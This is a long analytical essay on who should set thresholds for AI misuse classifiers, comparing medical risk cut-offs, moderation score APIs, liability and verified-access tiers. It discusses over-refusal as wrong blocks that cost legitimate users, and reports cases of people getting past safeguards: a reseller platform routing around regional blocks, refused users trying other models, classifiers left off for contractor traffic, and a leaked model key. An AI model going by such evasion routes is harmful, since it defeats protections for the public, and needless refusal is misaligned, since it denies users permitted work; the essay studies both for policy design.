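| 10% | 398 | 177 | 189 | 80 |
| 31% | 361 | 89 | 138 | 105 |
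| 50% | 312 | 59 | 157 | 143 |

Using the 31% threshold results in 100 fewer errors than using the 6% threshold, but about 25 more patients die or suffer severe harm. It also leads to worse outcomes than ignoring the model and operating on everyone. Minimising errors treats a needless operation and a missed cancer as equally bad, although on these figures the missed cancer is 16 times as bad. People don't need to know exactly how bad each error is to choose sensibly, since the 6% and 10% thresholds in the table lead to almost the same amount of harm.

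The estimates of harm in this example are rough. Wynants and colleagues point out that good data on such harms are rarely available, and that doctors and patients tend to value outcomes differently. They think the patients' views ultimately matter more. A patient who is very afraid of cancer might accept a threshold of 1%, which means accepting up to 99 needless operations for each cancer detected.

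The right threshold also depends on what the doctor plans to do and on the health system. Surgery calls for a higher threshold than a scan. A false positive does more harm where waiting lists are long, because it delays treatment for someone who needs it. Experts disagree even about the same disease. In 2013, two American heart associations lowered the recommended risk threshold for preventive treatment of cardiovascular disease, and another US body later recommended a higher one. For these reasons, Wynants and colleagues want developers to report a model's performance at several thresholds instead of building one in.

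### Judging a model when users choose different thresholds

If users can choose different thresholds, a developer needs another way to show that a model is worth using. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed decision curve analysis for this purpose in 2006. The method starts from the threshold probability. *Decision curve analysis*, a later paper on the method, defines this as the lowest predicted risk at which a doctor or patient would choose to intervene. Someone who would accept surgery at a 20% risk of cancer, but no lower, is treating one detected cancer as worth four needless operations. The threshold therefore shows how the person weighs detecting a cancer against avoiding a needless operation, so nobody has to ask for that separately.

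The formula in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* uses the threshold t both to sort the patients and to weigh the errors. With π as the base rate, it is:

net benefit = detection rate × π − false positive rate × (1 − π) × t / (1 − t)

A decision curve plots this number over a range of thresholds, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one always scores zero. The published rates for ADNEX give these values:

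| Threshold | Net benefit of using ADNEX | Net benefit of operating on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.387 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.378 | 0.344 |
| 20% | 0.352 | 0.263 |
| 50% | 0.253 | −0.180 |

A net benefit of 0.387 is equivalent to detecting 387 cancers among 1,000 patients with no needless operations. ADNEX has a higher net benefit than both alternatives at every threshold in the table, so patients with different attitudes to surgery can all use it. But for someone with a 6% threshold, the gain over operating on everyone is small, equivalent to detecting about 15 more cancers per 1,000 patients.

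Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, stress that a developer can draw a decision curve from an ordinary dataset without collecting data on costs or preferences. Someone still has to decide which range of thresholds on the curve matters. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, recommend choosing that range beforehand with clinicians and patient groups, because a single threshold is unlikely to suit every setting and person. In one of their examples, a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years does no better than treating everyone if the threshold is below 38%. It would be useless to a patient who wants treatment at a 20% risk, but it could help one who would accept treatment only at a 50% risk.

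A decision curve doesn't always show which model is best, because one may be better at low thresholds and another at high ones. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, deal with this by averaging over the thresholds users might choose. They start from regret, the extra loss from a decision compared with the one a person would have made with perfect foresight. Suppose a missed case has a loss of 1 and an intervention has a loss of c. A needless intervention then has a regret of c, and a missed case has a regret of 1 − c, because intervening would have had a loss of c anyway. If the model is calibrated, the best threshold is c.

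Suppose a model gives a healthy patient a 30% risk. Users with thresholds below 0.3 intervene needlessly, and each has a regret equal to their threshold. The rest correctly do nothing and have no regret. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average regret is 0.3² / 2, or 0.045, which is half the forecast's squared error of 0.09. The same relation holds for every forecast, so the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a set of forecasts, is proportional to the average regret of users whose thresholds are evenly spread.

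Accuracy, the share of correct classifications at a 50% threshold, measures regret only for users who think both errors are equally bad. Flores and colleagues cite criminal sentencing as a case where few people do. William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, Benjamin Franklin put the number at a hundred, and a survey of US law students about burglary found a median of five. These ratios imply convicting only if the probability of guilt is above 91%, 99% and 83% respectively. Yet when Flores and colleagues had an AI model review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, and fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score.

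A developer who selects models by accuracy can also choose the wrong one. In *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*, Harrell describes a simulation of 400 people whose risk depended strongly on both age and sex. The model with the highest accuracy did not include sex. Users who set their own thresholds for such a model would have worse estimates, and they couldn't tell this from its accuracy.

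The ordinary Brier score is a poor fit for misuse classifiers because it gives most of its weight to thresholds nobody would use. If stopping a harmful request is worth between 1,000 and 1,000,000 wrong blocks, the sensible thresholds lie between 0.1% and 0.0001%, and only a thousandth of the weight falls there. Flores and colleagues provide versions that cover a limited range. Their bounded Brier score would still put about 90% of its weight on values between 1,000 and 10,000 wrong blocks. Their bounded log loss spreads the weight almost equally over each tenfold step, which is better if experts disagree about the right value by orders of magnitude. Both measures rely on the base rate being the same in testing and in use, so a provider would have to test on realistic traffic.

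### The argument applied to AI filters

A hospital, a children's tutoring company and a computer security firm might all build products on the same AI model. If the hospital's chatbot refuses to tell a pharmacist which dose of a painkiller is fatal, it may delay a poisoned patient's treatment. If the tutoring chatbot refuses to tell a 12-year-old, the child can ask a teacher, while answering could endanger a distressed child. The security firm needs working attack code to test its clients' systems with their permission, and a refusal stops that work.

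Suppose the hospital thinks answering a harmful question about doses is 10 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one, and the tutoring company thinks it is 1,000 times as bad. The hospital should then block questions that have more than about a 9% chance of being harmful, and the tutoring company should block those above about 0.1%. If a question has a 2% chance of being harmful, the hospital should answer it and the tutoring company should block it. A provider that uses one threshold for both will make the wrong decision for one of them, however good its classifier is.

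Deployers also know more than the provider about who is asking. Suppose a score of 2% is correct for the provider's traffic as a whole, where 1 in 1,000 questions of this kind is harmful. Bayes' theorem then gives a likelihood ratio of about 20. If only 1 in 100,000 such questions from logged-in hospital staff is harmful, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.02%. If 1 in 100 such questions to the tutor comes from a child at risk, the probability is about 17%. Harrell describes this correction for logistic regression. It assumes that a given score is equally strong evidence in both places, which is only roughly true, since pharmacists' ordinary questions look more alarming than most people's. A deployer could measure the difference on its own logs if it had the scores. With only a yes or no at the provider's threshold, it can't tell a request that barely crossed the threshold from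 one that scored far above it.

Deployers can also better handle scores in the middle of the range, where Harrell advises getting more information. A hospital can ask a senior pharmacist to approve the answer, the tutoring company can alert a teacher, and the security firm can check whether its client authorised the test. The provider sees only the conversation and perhaps the account's history. Deployers hear directly from users about bad refusals and embarrassing answers, so they have the knowledge and motive to revise a poor threshold.

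Research on online comments gives some evidence that a single setting serves people badly. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that personalised tuning could make one-size-fits-all classifiers of toxic comments 86% more accurate on average. This is only indirect evidence about thresholds for dangerous requests, because people disagree far more about which comments are toxic than about whether strangers should get help making a nerve agent.

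### Tools that already release scores

Several companies already give deployers scores, mainly for abusive or offensive content, and let them choose the cut-off. Their documentation shows how much work the choice involves.

OpenAI has changed its account of what its moderation scores mean. Older documentation, quoted in the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned developers not to read the scores as probabilities. OpenAI's announcement of its current moderation model, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), said that the company had calibrated the scores to reflect the likelihood that content matches a category, and that this would give developers finer control. It also promised that scores would be much more consistent across future models, although OpenAI's guide still warns that custom cut-offs may need recalibration.

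The guide recommends that deployers start with OpenAI's own yes-or-no flag and then use the scores for logging, routing and human review. It suggests no cut-off for any category, so deployers have to find their own. OpenAI also notes that the classifier can flag a refusal if it discusses the harmful content it declines to provide. And if a deployer shows users a reply while the model is still writing it, the scores arrive only after the reply is finished, too late to withhold it.

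Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity, has given more specific advice. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. A score of 0.9 means about 9 in 10 people would consider the comment toxic. According to a copy of the service's documentation posted by ModsysML, a moderation software project, a site with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. A large publisher that can check every comment might spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is uncertain. The documentation suggests thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9 for research on harassment and, to reduce bias, 0.9 or 0.95 for filtering AI training data. It advises against using the scores for moderation without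 human involvement.

One use of Perspective warned commenters as well as showing scores to moderators. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to commenting software for newsrooms, describes a threshold of 0.8 that each newsroom could change. Commenters whose drafts exceeded it received a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the new version still scored too high, it went to a moderator, who could see the score. The warning got people to adapt to the classifier, which helps if they become politer. But the same warning would help an attacker reword a dangerous request without changing its purpose.

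Perspective is still running in October 2026, but its last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw will not directly help users migrate. Deployers that tuned a threshold to Perspective's scores will have to tune a new one for another tool, because a score of 0.8 may mean something quite different on another classifier's scale.

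The same score can mean different things even within one product. Unitary, a content moderation company, tells customers in *How to select thresholds* that its scores are uncalibrated, so a 0.7 for one hate symbol is not comparable to a 0.7 for another. It recommends that customers use labelled examples from their own traffic to choose a separate threshold for each category. The sample scores in Protecto's *Toxicity Score Examples* show the risk of relying on a single category. "You are ugly, nobody likes you" scores 0.97 for toxicity, and a conditional death threat scores 0.83. A deployer that blocked only on toxicity, at 0.9, would stop the insult and let the threat through. A separate threshold for threats would catch the death threat, which scores 0.81 in that category, while the insult scores zero.

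Some companies publish open-weight guard models, which are safety classifiers that anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, labels a conversation "safe" or "unsafe", and a deployer can use the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as a score. A deployer that runs its own copy can keep the same version for years, so its threshold will keep working the same way even if the provider updates the model or closes a service. The deployer still has to collect labelled examples and check whether the scores are calibrated for its own users.

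### Conditions and exceptions

The medical argument depends on four conditions, which hold for ADNEX but may not hold for a misuse classifier:

- Whoever chooses the threshold bears the costs of both errors. A patient who declines surgery takes the risk of a missed cancer herself, whereas an attack that a deployer's filter fails to stop may kill people who have never used the product.
- The score is calibrated. A 6% threshold makes sense only if the score is a real probability, and a misuse score may not be one.
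- The person scored does not adapt to the score. A tumour looks the same on ultrasound whether or not the patient knows the formula, but an attacker who sees a score can reword the request and try again.
- There is time to deliberate. A patient can discuss a 10% risk with her doctor, while a filter has to act within seconds.

Scores can be useful even if they are not perfectly calibrated. Riley and colleagues used data from 38,642 patients to test a model that predicts death after a heart attack. The model overestimated risks above 20% but was accurate between 5% and 10%, where doctors are more likely to make decisions. Calibration is harder to check for misuse classifiers, because the thresholds that matter for rare and severe harm are far below 1%, and checking a probability of 0.01% takes an enormous number of labelled requests.

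Harrell argues for probabilities but thinks classification is appropriate when a problem has a clear right answer and little randomness, as in recognising printed letters. Some of a misuse classifier's work is like this. Experts would usually agree on whether a text contains instructions for making a nerve agent, so a yes or no loses little information. They would agree less easily on whether the person asking intends harm. Two people can send the same question about a toxin, one to prepare for an exam and the other to prepare an attack, just as two patients with identical test results can have different outcomes. Harrell's argument is therefore stronger for judgements about intent than for judgements about content.

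The other exception is urgency. Wynants and colleagues accept that emergency medicine leaves little room for discussion, and that risk groups with a recommended action for each are useful there. AI filtering leaves at least as little, since nobody can deliberate over each of a million requests. A deployer can deliberate in advance by studying its own traffic and choosing a threshold before launch, but that threshold then applies to every user. If a hospital's managers choose one for the whole staff, a toxicologist and a receptionist get the same filter. The managers have then assumed that each kind of filter error is equally harmful for both, as Harrell accuses analysts of doing.

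## The case for a provider-fixed threshold: a miss harms other people

The medical argument assumes that whoever chooses the threshold bears the consequences of both kinds of error, as a patient with an ovarian tumour does, but someone who asks an AI model about a toxin bears only one. If the classifier wrongly blocks the question, the requester loses an answer. If it misses a question from someone planning an attack, any resulting harm falls on people outside the conversation. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality, and people usually take too little care to prevent it. This is the main argument for having the provider set the threshold.

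The patient also needs the risk estimate, because she can't know whether her tumour is malignant. Requesters already know why they are asking, so a student who sees a score of 0.3 learns only how the classifier rated her question.

### How the threshold depends on who pays

In the expected-cost threshold, C / (C + B), B counts the harm to everybody. Suppose that whoever chooses the threshold pays all of C, the cost of a wrong block, but only a share s of the harm from a miss. The best threshold for that person is then:

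private threshold = C / (C + s × B)

A requester who bears none of the harm would set the threshold at 1. Only a request certain to be harmful could reach it, so in practice the filter would never block anything. An attacker has an even stronger reason to leave the filter off, since he wants the answer.

The table shows the effect when C is 1 and B is 10,000. The last two columns use settings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for the invented classifier that scored a million requests, ten of them harmful.

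| Share of the harm the chooser bears | Private threshold (probability) | Setting the chooser prefers | Harmful requests missed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.9 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 9% | no filter | 10 |
| 0% | 100% | no filter | 10 |

A deployer that bears 1% of the harm will block a request only when the probability of misuse is above about 1%, roughly a hundred times the threshold it would pick if it counted the harm to everyone. With this classifier, it would set the cutoff at a score of 0.9 instead of 0.4. That spares about 9,900 legitimate requests per million but lets five harmful ones through, which do as much damage as 50,000 wrong blocks. The deployer can make this choice even if it estimates every probability correctly, because 99% of the damage falls on other people.

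If a single request has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, answering it avoids an expected loss of about 1 but creates an expected harm of 50. Only 0.5 of that 50 falls on the deployer, so it gains about 0.5 by answering and does so. Everyone else is worse off by 49.5.

This arithmetic is a little unfair to deployers, which rarely pay the whole cost of a wrong block either. A blocked user loses an afternoon's work, while the deployer loses at most a customer. If the deployer bears a share a of C, its threshold becomes:

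private threshold = (a × C) / (a × C + s × B)

Only the ratio of s to a matters, so a deployer that bore 1% of the harm from each kind of error would choose exactly the right threshold. The argument for taking the choice away from deployers therefore depends on their bearing a much larger share of the harm from wrong blocks than from misses. This is very plausible for biological weapons, because users complain about a bad refusal the same day, while an attack might come years later and investigators might never trace it to a particular chatbot.

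The claim is much weaker for other kinds of content. If a newspaper's filter lets abuse into the comment section, its own readers see the abuse and some of them leave. The newspaper bears much of the harm from both missed abuse and wrongly blocked comments, so it makes sense for it to choose its own threshold for toxic comments.

### The most permissive deployer

Attackers can choose which product to use. Suppose 1,000 deployers build on the same model, and the filter catches 90% of harmful requests at 999 of them and none at the other. If attackers picked a deployer at random, the filters would catch 89.9% of harmful requests. If half of the attackers went to the lax deployer, the filters would catch 45%, and if all of them did, the filters would catch nothing. When attackers seek out lax deployers, protection depends mostly on the most permissive one they can reach, so the average threshold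 is a poor guide to safety.

With enough deployers, at least one will almost certainly set a dangerously high threshold. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 63% with 1,000 deployers and over 99% with 5,000. Some may also choose a high threshold on purpose, to attract customers whose requests other products block.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a business of roughly this kind among its cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. The case involved a request for help with a grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more virulent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*, the request came through an outside platform that specifically served customers who wanted to avoid content restrictions.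 The platform used unofficial resellers and routed its traffic through the United States to get around Anthropic's regional blocks. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the same people repeatedly tried to reach Claude through services that keep no data.

In this case the provider's filter worked even though the platform did not want to filter at all. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic's own biology classifiers flagged the request, and that the user responded to the refusal by trying less restricted models. If the platform had controlled the threshold, it would presumably have set it very high.

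The case is good evidence that refused users try other services, but not that a lax deployer has ever helped anyone make a weapon. Anthropic is the only source for it and can describe only the people it caught. The company also could not always tell weapons work from legitimate medical study, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, and blocked the activity without waiting for certainty.

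For the weakest-link argument to hold, attackers have to find the lax deployer and get access to its product, and the provider has to overlook the sudden concentration of dangerous requests at one customer. Attackers can find the lax deployer by trying the same question in many products. Access depends on the product. An outsider can easily get into a public app that accepts anonymous sign-ups, but would struggle to get into a hospital chatbot that only staff can use, however high its threshold.

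The largest assumption is that attackers can't get the same help from another company. If they can, a strict threshold on one provider's model mostly sends them elsewhere, and B falls because the blocked answer was available anyway. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* mentions that some other companies have adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons, but a determined attacker could still move to a company that hasn't. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the security side of that report, claims that openly available models such as GLM 5.3 are already as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only, but gives no measurements to support this. If it is right, fixing thresholds at each provider isn't enough, because attackers can use a model that no provider controls. If the most capable models are well ahead of those anyone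 can download, the provider's threshold still protects people until the downloadable models catch up.

There are also two reasons to think a provider can choose better than a deployer, even when both mean well. The first is that B depends on how much the model can help an attacker, which the provider tests before release. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic put lighter rules on its older models because tests had shown that they couldn't give real help with dangerous biological research, and tightened the rules for newer models that can handle harder scientific work. A company that builds a tutoring app has neither the experts nor the security clearance to repeat such tests.

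The other is that an attacker can divide a project into questions that look harmless one at a time and send them to ten products. Each deployer sees a tenth of the project, but the provider can see all of it if it keeps the data and links the accounts. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks by hijacked accounts only because it looked across many requests over time, and it is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. But this advantage is an argument for monitoring by the provider, which could monitor all traffic and still let deployers choose when to block.

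The weakest-link argument allows a deployer to be stricter than the provider. If a tutoring company blocks more than it has to, attackers gain nothing, and most of the harm falls on its own users. The argument therefore supports a maximum threshold for severe misuse, which deployers may lower. It has no bearing on whether to show the scores, since a provider could fix the threshold and still publish every score. The concern that attackers would use published scores to rewrite their requests is a separate argument.

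### Medical cut-offs that protect other people

Doctors don't always leave the cut-off to the patient. Even Wynants and colleagues, who think patients' views should matter most, note that reaching the best result for society means counting costs to society, such as lost work, as well as costs to the individual. When a mistake can seriously injure strangers, public authorities often fix the cut-off by rule.

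In Great Britain, for example, the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency decides whether a person who has had a seizure may drive. Its medical standards accept a risk of another seizure of up to 20% a year for a car driver, but only up to 2% for a lorry or bus driver. For someone with epilepsy, this usually means a year without seizures before driving a car, and ten years without seizures or epilepsy medication before driving a lorry. Drivers can't choose a higher limit, even if they consider the risk worth taking.

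Under the expected-cost rule, a 20% threshold implies that keeping a dangerous driver off the road is worth roughly 4 needless bans, and a 2% threshold implies roughly 49. The agency is acting as if a seizure in a lorry driver were about 12 times as bad as one in a car driver, assuming that losing a licence harms both drivers equally. The real figure is probably higher, since a lorry driver may also lose a job. The difference is reasonable because lorries do more damage and their drivers spend more time on the road. Both limits concern the risk of having any seizure in a year, not just one at the wheel, so the comparison between them is more meaningful than either number alone.

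Blood donation is closer to AI filtering because its tests have a numerical cut-off. The US Food and Drug Administration requires blood centres to test donations for HIV, hepatitis B, hepatitis C and other infections. The instructions for each licensed test define the signal level at which a sample counts as reactive. Apart from narrow exceptions, a blood centre can't release a reactive unit, even if the donor is sure that the result is wrong. Donors are often right, because infection is rare among them and many reactive results are false alarms. But a false alarm wastes a bag of blood, worries the donor and may stop them from donating again, while a miss could infect the recipient.

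The American rules don't require a centre to carry out all the same tests when patients store blood for their own later operations and no one else can receive it. The test and the diseases are the same in both situations, but the donor and the recipient are now one person, who bears the consequences of both kinds of error.

Isolation rules for infectious disease show how a government can help the people it restricts to protect others. From September 2020 to February 2022, the law in England required people to isolate after the health service told them of a positive COVID-19 test, with fines starting at £1,000. The same people could refuse treatment, since that choice mainly affected themselves. The government also offered £500 to people on low incomes who lost earnings by staying at home. Some of those who isolated had received a false positive, and the payment made up for part of their loss.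 Similarly, falling back to a less capable model reduces what an AI user loses when a classifier flags them by mistake.

All three examples support taking the choice away from the individual, but they do not show that a private company should have it. A licensing agency doesn't earn money from drivers who pass its test, and courts and legislatures can overrule it. A closer equivalent for AI would be a threshold that a regulator sets or approves. Without such a regulator, only the provider controls every route to its model.

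### Could liability give deployers the right incentives?

If the problem is that deployers don't pay for the harm they allow, the law could make them pay. A deployer that had to compensate every victim would have s = 1 in the formula and would choose the same threshold as someone who counted everyone's losses. It could set that threshold using what it knows about its customers, so the provider wouldn't have to guess what a hospital or a security firm needs.

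This works well for moderate harms that investigators can trace, such as fraud against a known victim, but badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, a passage the blogger thezvi quotes with approval in *Anthropic Risk Report*. One such event would therefore cause tens of trillions of dollars in damage. If a court orders a deployer with $10 million in assets to pay for $10 trillion of damage, the deployer can pay only a millionth of it. With B at 10,000, the deployer bears only 0.01, so its private threshold is 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 99%, despite full legal liability.

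A provider worth $1 trillion could pay a tenth of the same damage, which gives a threshold of 0.1%. That is still ten times the correct 0.01%, but far closer to it than the small deployer's 99%. Insurance could narrow the difference, since an insurer would charge more for a lax threshold, but insurers also limit how much they will pay. Victims would also have to prove that a particular product's answer led to the attack. If they could do so only one time in ten, the deployer's expected share of the damage would fall to a tenth of what it was.

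Liability can work alongside a provider-fixed threshold. Anthropic (2026) argues in its *Advanced AI Framework* that following a federal safety regime should not by itself protect anyone from liability under state law. Under that approach, a provider that follows a rule on thresholds would still have a reason to do better than the rule requires.

### Verified institutions

A hospital with named staff accounts poses less risk than a public app with anonymous users, and a single threshold for both doesn't account for that. Verifying staff doesn't make the hospital bear the harm of an attack, so s doesn't change, but the base rate of harmful requests is lower. If B is 10,000 and one in 100,000 anonymous requests is harmful, blocking requires a likelihood ratio of about 10. If only one in 10 million requests from verified staff is harmful, the required ratio rises to about 1,000.

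A deployer that bears 1% of the harm would require the same ratio of 1,000 even for anonymous users. That threshold would be as loose as the hospital's, but it would be right only for the deployer, while the hospital's is right for everyone concerned. An outsider who sees only the threshold can't tell the two cases apart, so someone has to check the institution, which has an obvious interest in passing.

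Anthropic already makes exceptions on this basis, and decides each case itself. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan to judge partners by their trustworthiness and the value of their work before adjusting their safeguards. In a 2025 description of its safeguards, Anthropic says it lets some users work without the blocking classifiers after its staff check whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information.

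Vetting doesn't remove the risk, because an institution with honest staff may still be careless with its passwords or test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes practices that the company asked outside testers to adopt if they work on unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards. Anthropic made the request after incidents in such partners' computer systems. A check on identity alone is therefore not enough to justify a looser threshold.

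### When the provider sets or applies the threshold badly

A provider's interests also differ from the public's. It loses money when customers leave over wrong blocks, and its competitors may gain by using a looser filter. Under the formula, a provider that bears 10% of the harm from wrong blocks and 1% of the harm from misses sets its threshold ten times too high.

A provider can also set the threshold too low. A wrong block can harm outsiders by delaying a vaccine that thousands of patients need, while the provider loses only the price of a subscription. If a provider bears 1% of the harm from wrong blocks and, through its reputation, 10% of the harm from misses, its threshold is ten times too low. The same company can make both mistakes at different times. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 after launch to flag far fewer benign requests.

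thezvi doubts that a company can judge such trade-offs fairly. He makes the point about Anthropic's conclusion that the benefits of its AI development outweigh the risks, and writes that the company obviously can't be objective about this. The same conflict arises over a classifier, where each wrong block costs the provider goodwill and most of the harm from a miss would fall on others.

A provider may also choose a sensible threshold and then fail to apply it. Anthropic disclosed a serious failure of this kind in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, gives the fullest press account. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access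 and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so reviewers received no sign that something was wrong.

Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out someone trying to build a weapon. Most of the contractors could hold open conversations with the models instead of only rating fixed answers. According to Constantin, Anthropic thought that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a job testing the models' defences would have given the attacker what they needed.

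Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check what the contractors had written, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from deliberate safety testing. The company found no evidence of worrying misuse in the remaining 62, ai.rud.is reports. At the invented example's rate of 10 harmful requests per million, the 133 million exchanges would have included about 1,330. Either paid contractors misuse models far less often than that, or Sonnet 5 missed many harmful requests.

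Anthropic's other reason for thinking that little harm resulted is that real help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. thezvi disagrees, arguing that an attacker might lack only one or two pieces of knowledge, which a single conversation could supply. Anthropic did raise its rating of the danger from known types of chemical and biological weapons, from "very low" in February to "low". Many news stories focused on a different rating, for the risk of AI systems pursuing harmful aims of their own. Anthropic raised that rating because of cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

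The episode weakens the case for relying on the provider, because central control allowed one wrong setting to remove the filter for 50,000 people for eleven months. If each vendor had run its own filter, a mistake at one would have left the other filters working. But the episode also shows the risk of delegating. Anthropic let the vendors decide whom to trust, although they would bear almost none of the harm if they chose badly, and many did not screen well enough. Deployers who set their own thresholds would likewise bear little of the harm from a miss.

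thezvi thinks the likeliest danger is that similar mistakes remain undiscovered, and says this was Anthropic's main worry too. In a separate incident in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Neither incident involved a badly chosen threshold. In both, people reached a model by a route where the normal safeguards did not apply, which no choice of threshold could have prevented.

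A provider that sets thresholds for everyone therefore needs someone outside the company to check both that the filter is running and where the threshold is set. Anthropic has a limited version of this. It says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. According to thezvi, the trust did not request a review of the August report, and he thinks it should request one next time.

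## The case for thresholds that vary with verified use

A provider can set the threshold itself and still flag fewer requests from customers whose identity and work it has verified. It can respond to doubtful requests with something milder than a refusal, and it can report its error rates to an outside auditor without showing scores to users. Supporters accept that missed misuse can harm strangers, so they don't want requesters or deployers to set the threshold, but they object to treating a vaccine laboratory like an anonymous account.

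### Why verification changes the calculation

Verification affects both the base rate and the harm done by a wrong block. In the earlier hospital example, the lower base rate among verified staff raised the likelihood ratio required for a block from about 10 to about 1,000. A wrong block also harms verified professionals more. A curious member of the public who can't get an answer about viral proteins loses a few minutes, while a laboratory may lose a week's work. If a wrong block does ten times as much harm to the laboratory, the required ratio rises again, to about 10,000.

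However, the benefit of stopping a harmful request, B, may be larger at a laboratory, because its trained staff, cell cultures and equipment make a harmful answer more likely to lead to an attack. If B is ten times larger, the required ratio falls back to about 1,000, which is still a much looser threshold than the one for anonymous users.

A user's own word doesn't have the same effect as verification. Anyone can begin a question with "I am a virologist", and an attacker has more reason to do so than a student, so the claim is hardly evidence of anything. A passport or a company registration is much harder to fake. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a blog post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, adds two practical reasons for checking identity: a banned user can't easily open another account, and police can find someone who used an account to plan an attack.

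### The same model with different safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic launched one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. On Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for a small group of companies that defend important software. It planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected biologists but keep the cyber ones. Verified users therefore get a looser filter only for the subject they work on.

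Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the same split for the next version, and Anthropic has kept it for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Because the two models differ only in their safeguards, the gap between their test results roughly measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

In cybersecurity, both Anthropic and OpenAI now sort verified users into tiers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company replaced a single level of access with three on 6 October 2026, and its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, began in February as Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added tiers for people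 willing to prove more about themselves.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the provider relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
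| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Authorised break-in tests and attack code, on more models, including specialised cyber models |

Applicants must give more evidence for higher tiers of access. For Defense, an individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A security firm that wants Red Team access needs a recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability. Without one, it must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent client reference or report. Anthropic and the US government together review each applicant for Specialized access.

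Anthropic forbids some uses at every level, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The cyber programme doesn't change the biology safeguards. Daybreak users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test.

OpenAI's tiers also depend on the model. A Daybreak Blue user gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but standard refusals on the more powerful GPT-6 Astra, where OpenAI requires Red approval for the looser setting. This fits the expected-cost rule, because B is larger for a model that can help an attacker more. Approved users must turn on the looser setting themselves, and on newer models they do so for each request, so they can keep the stricter filter for ordinary work.

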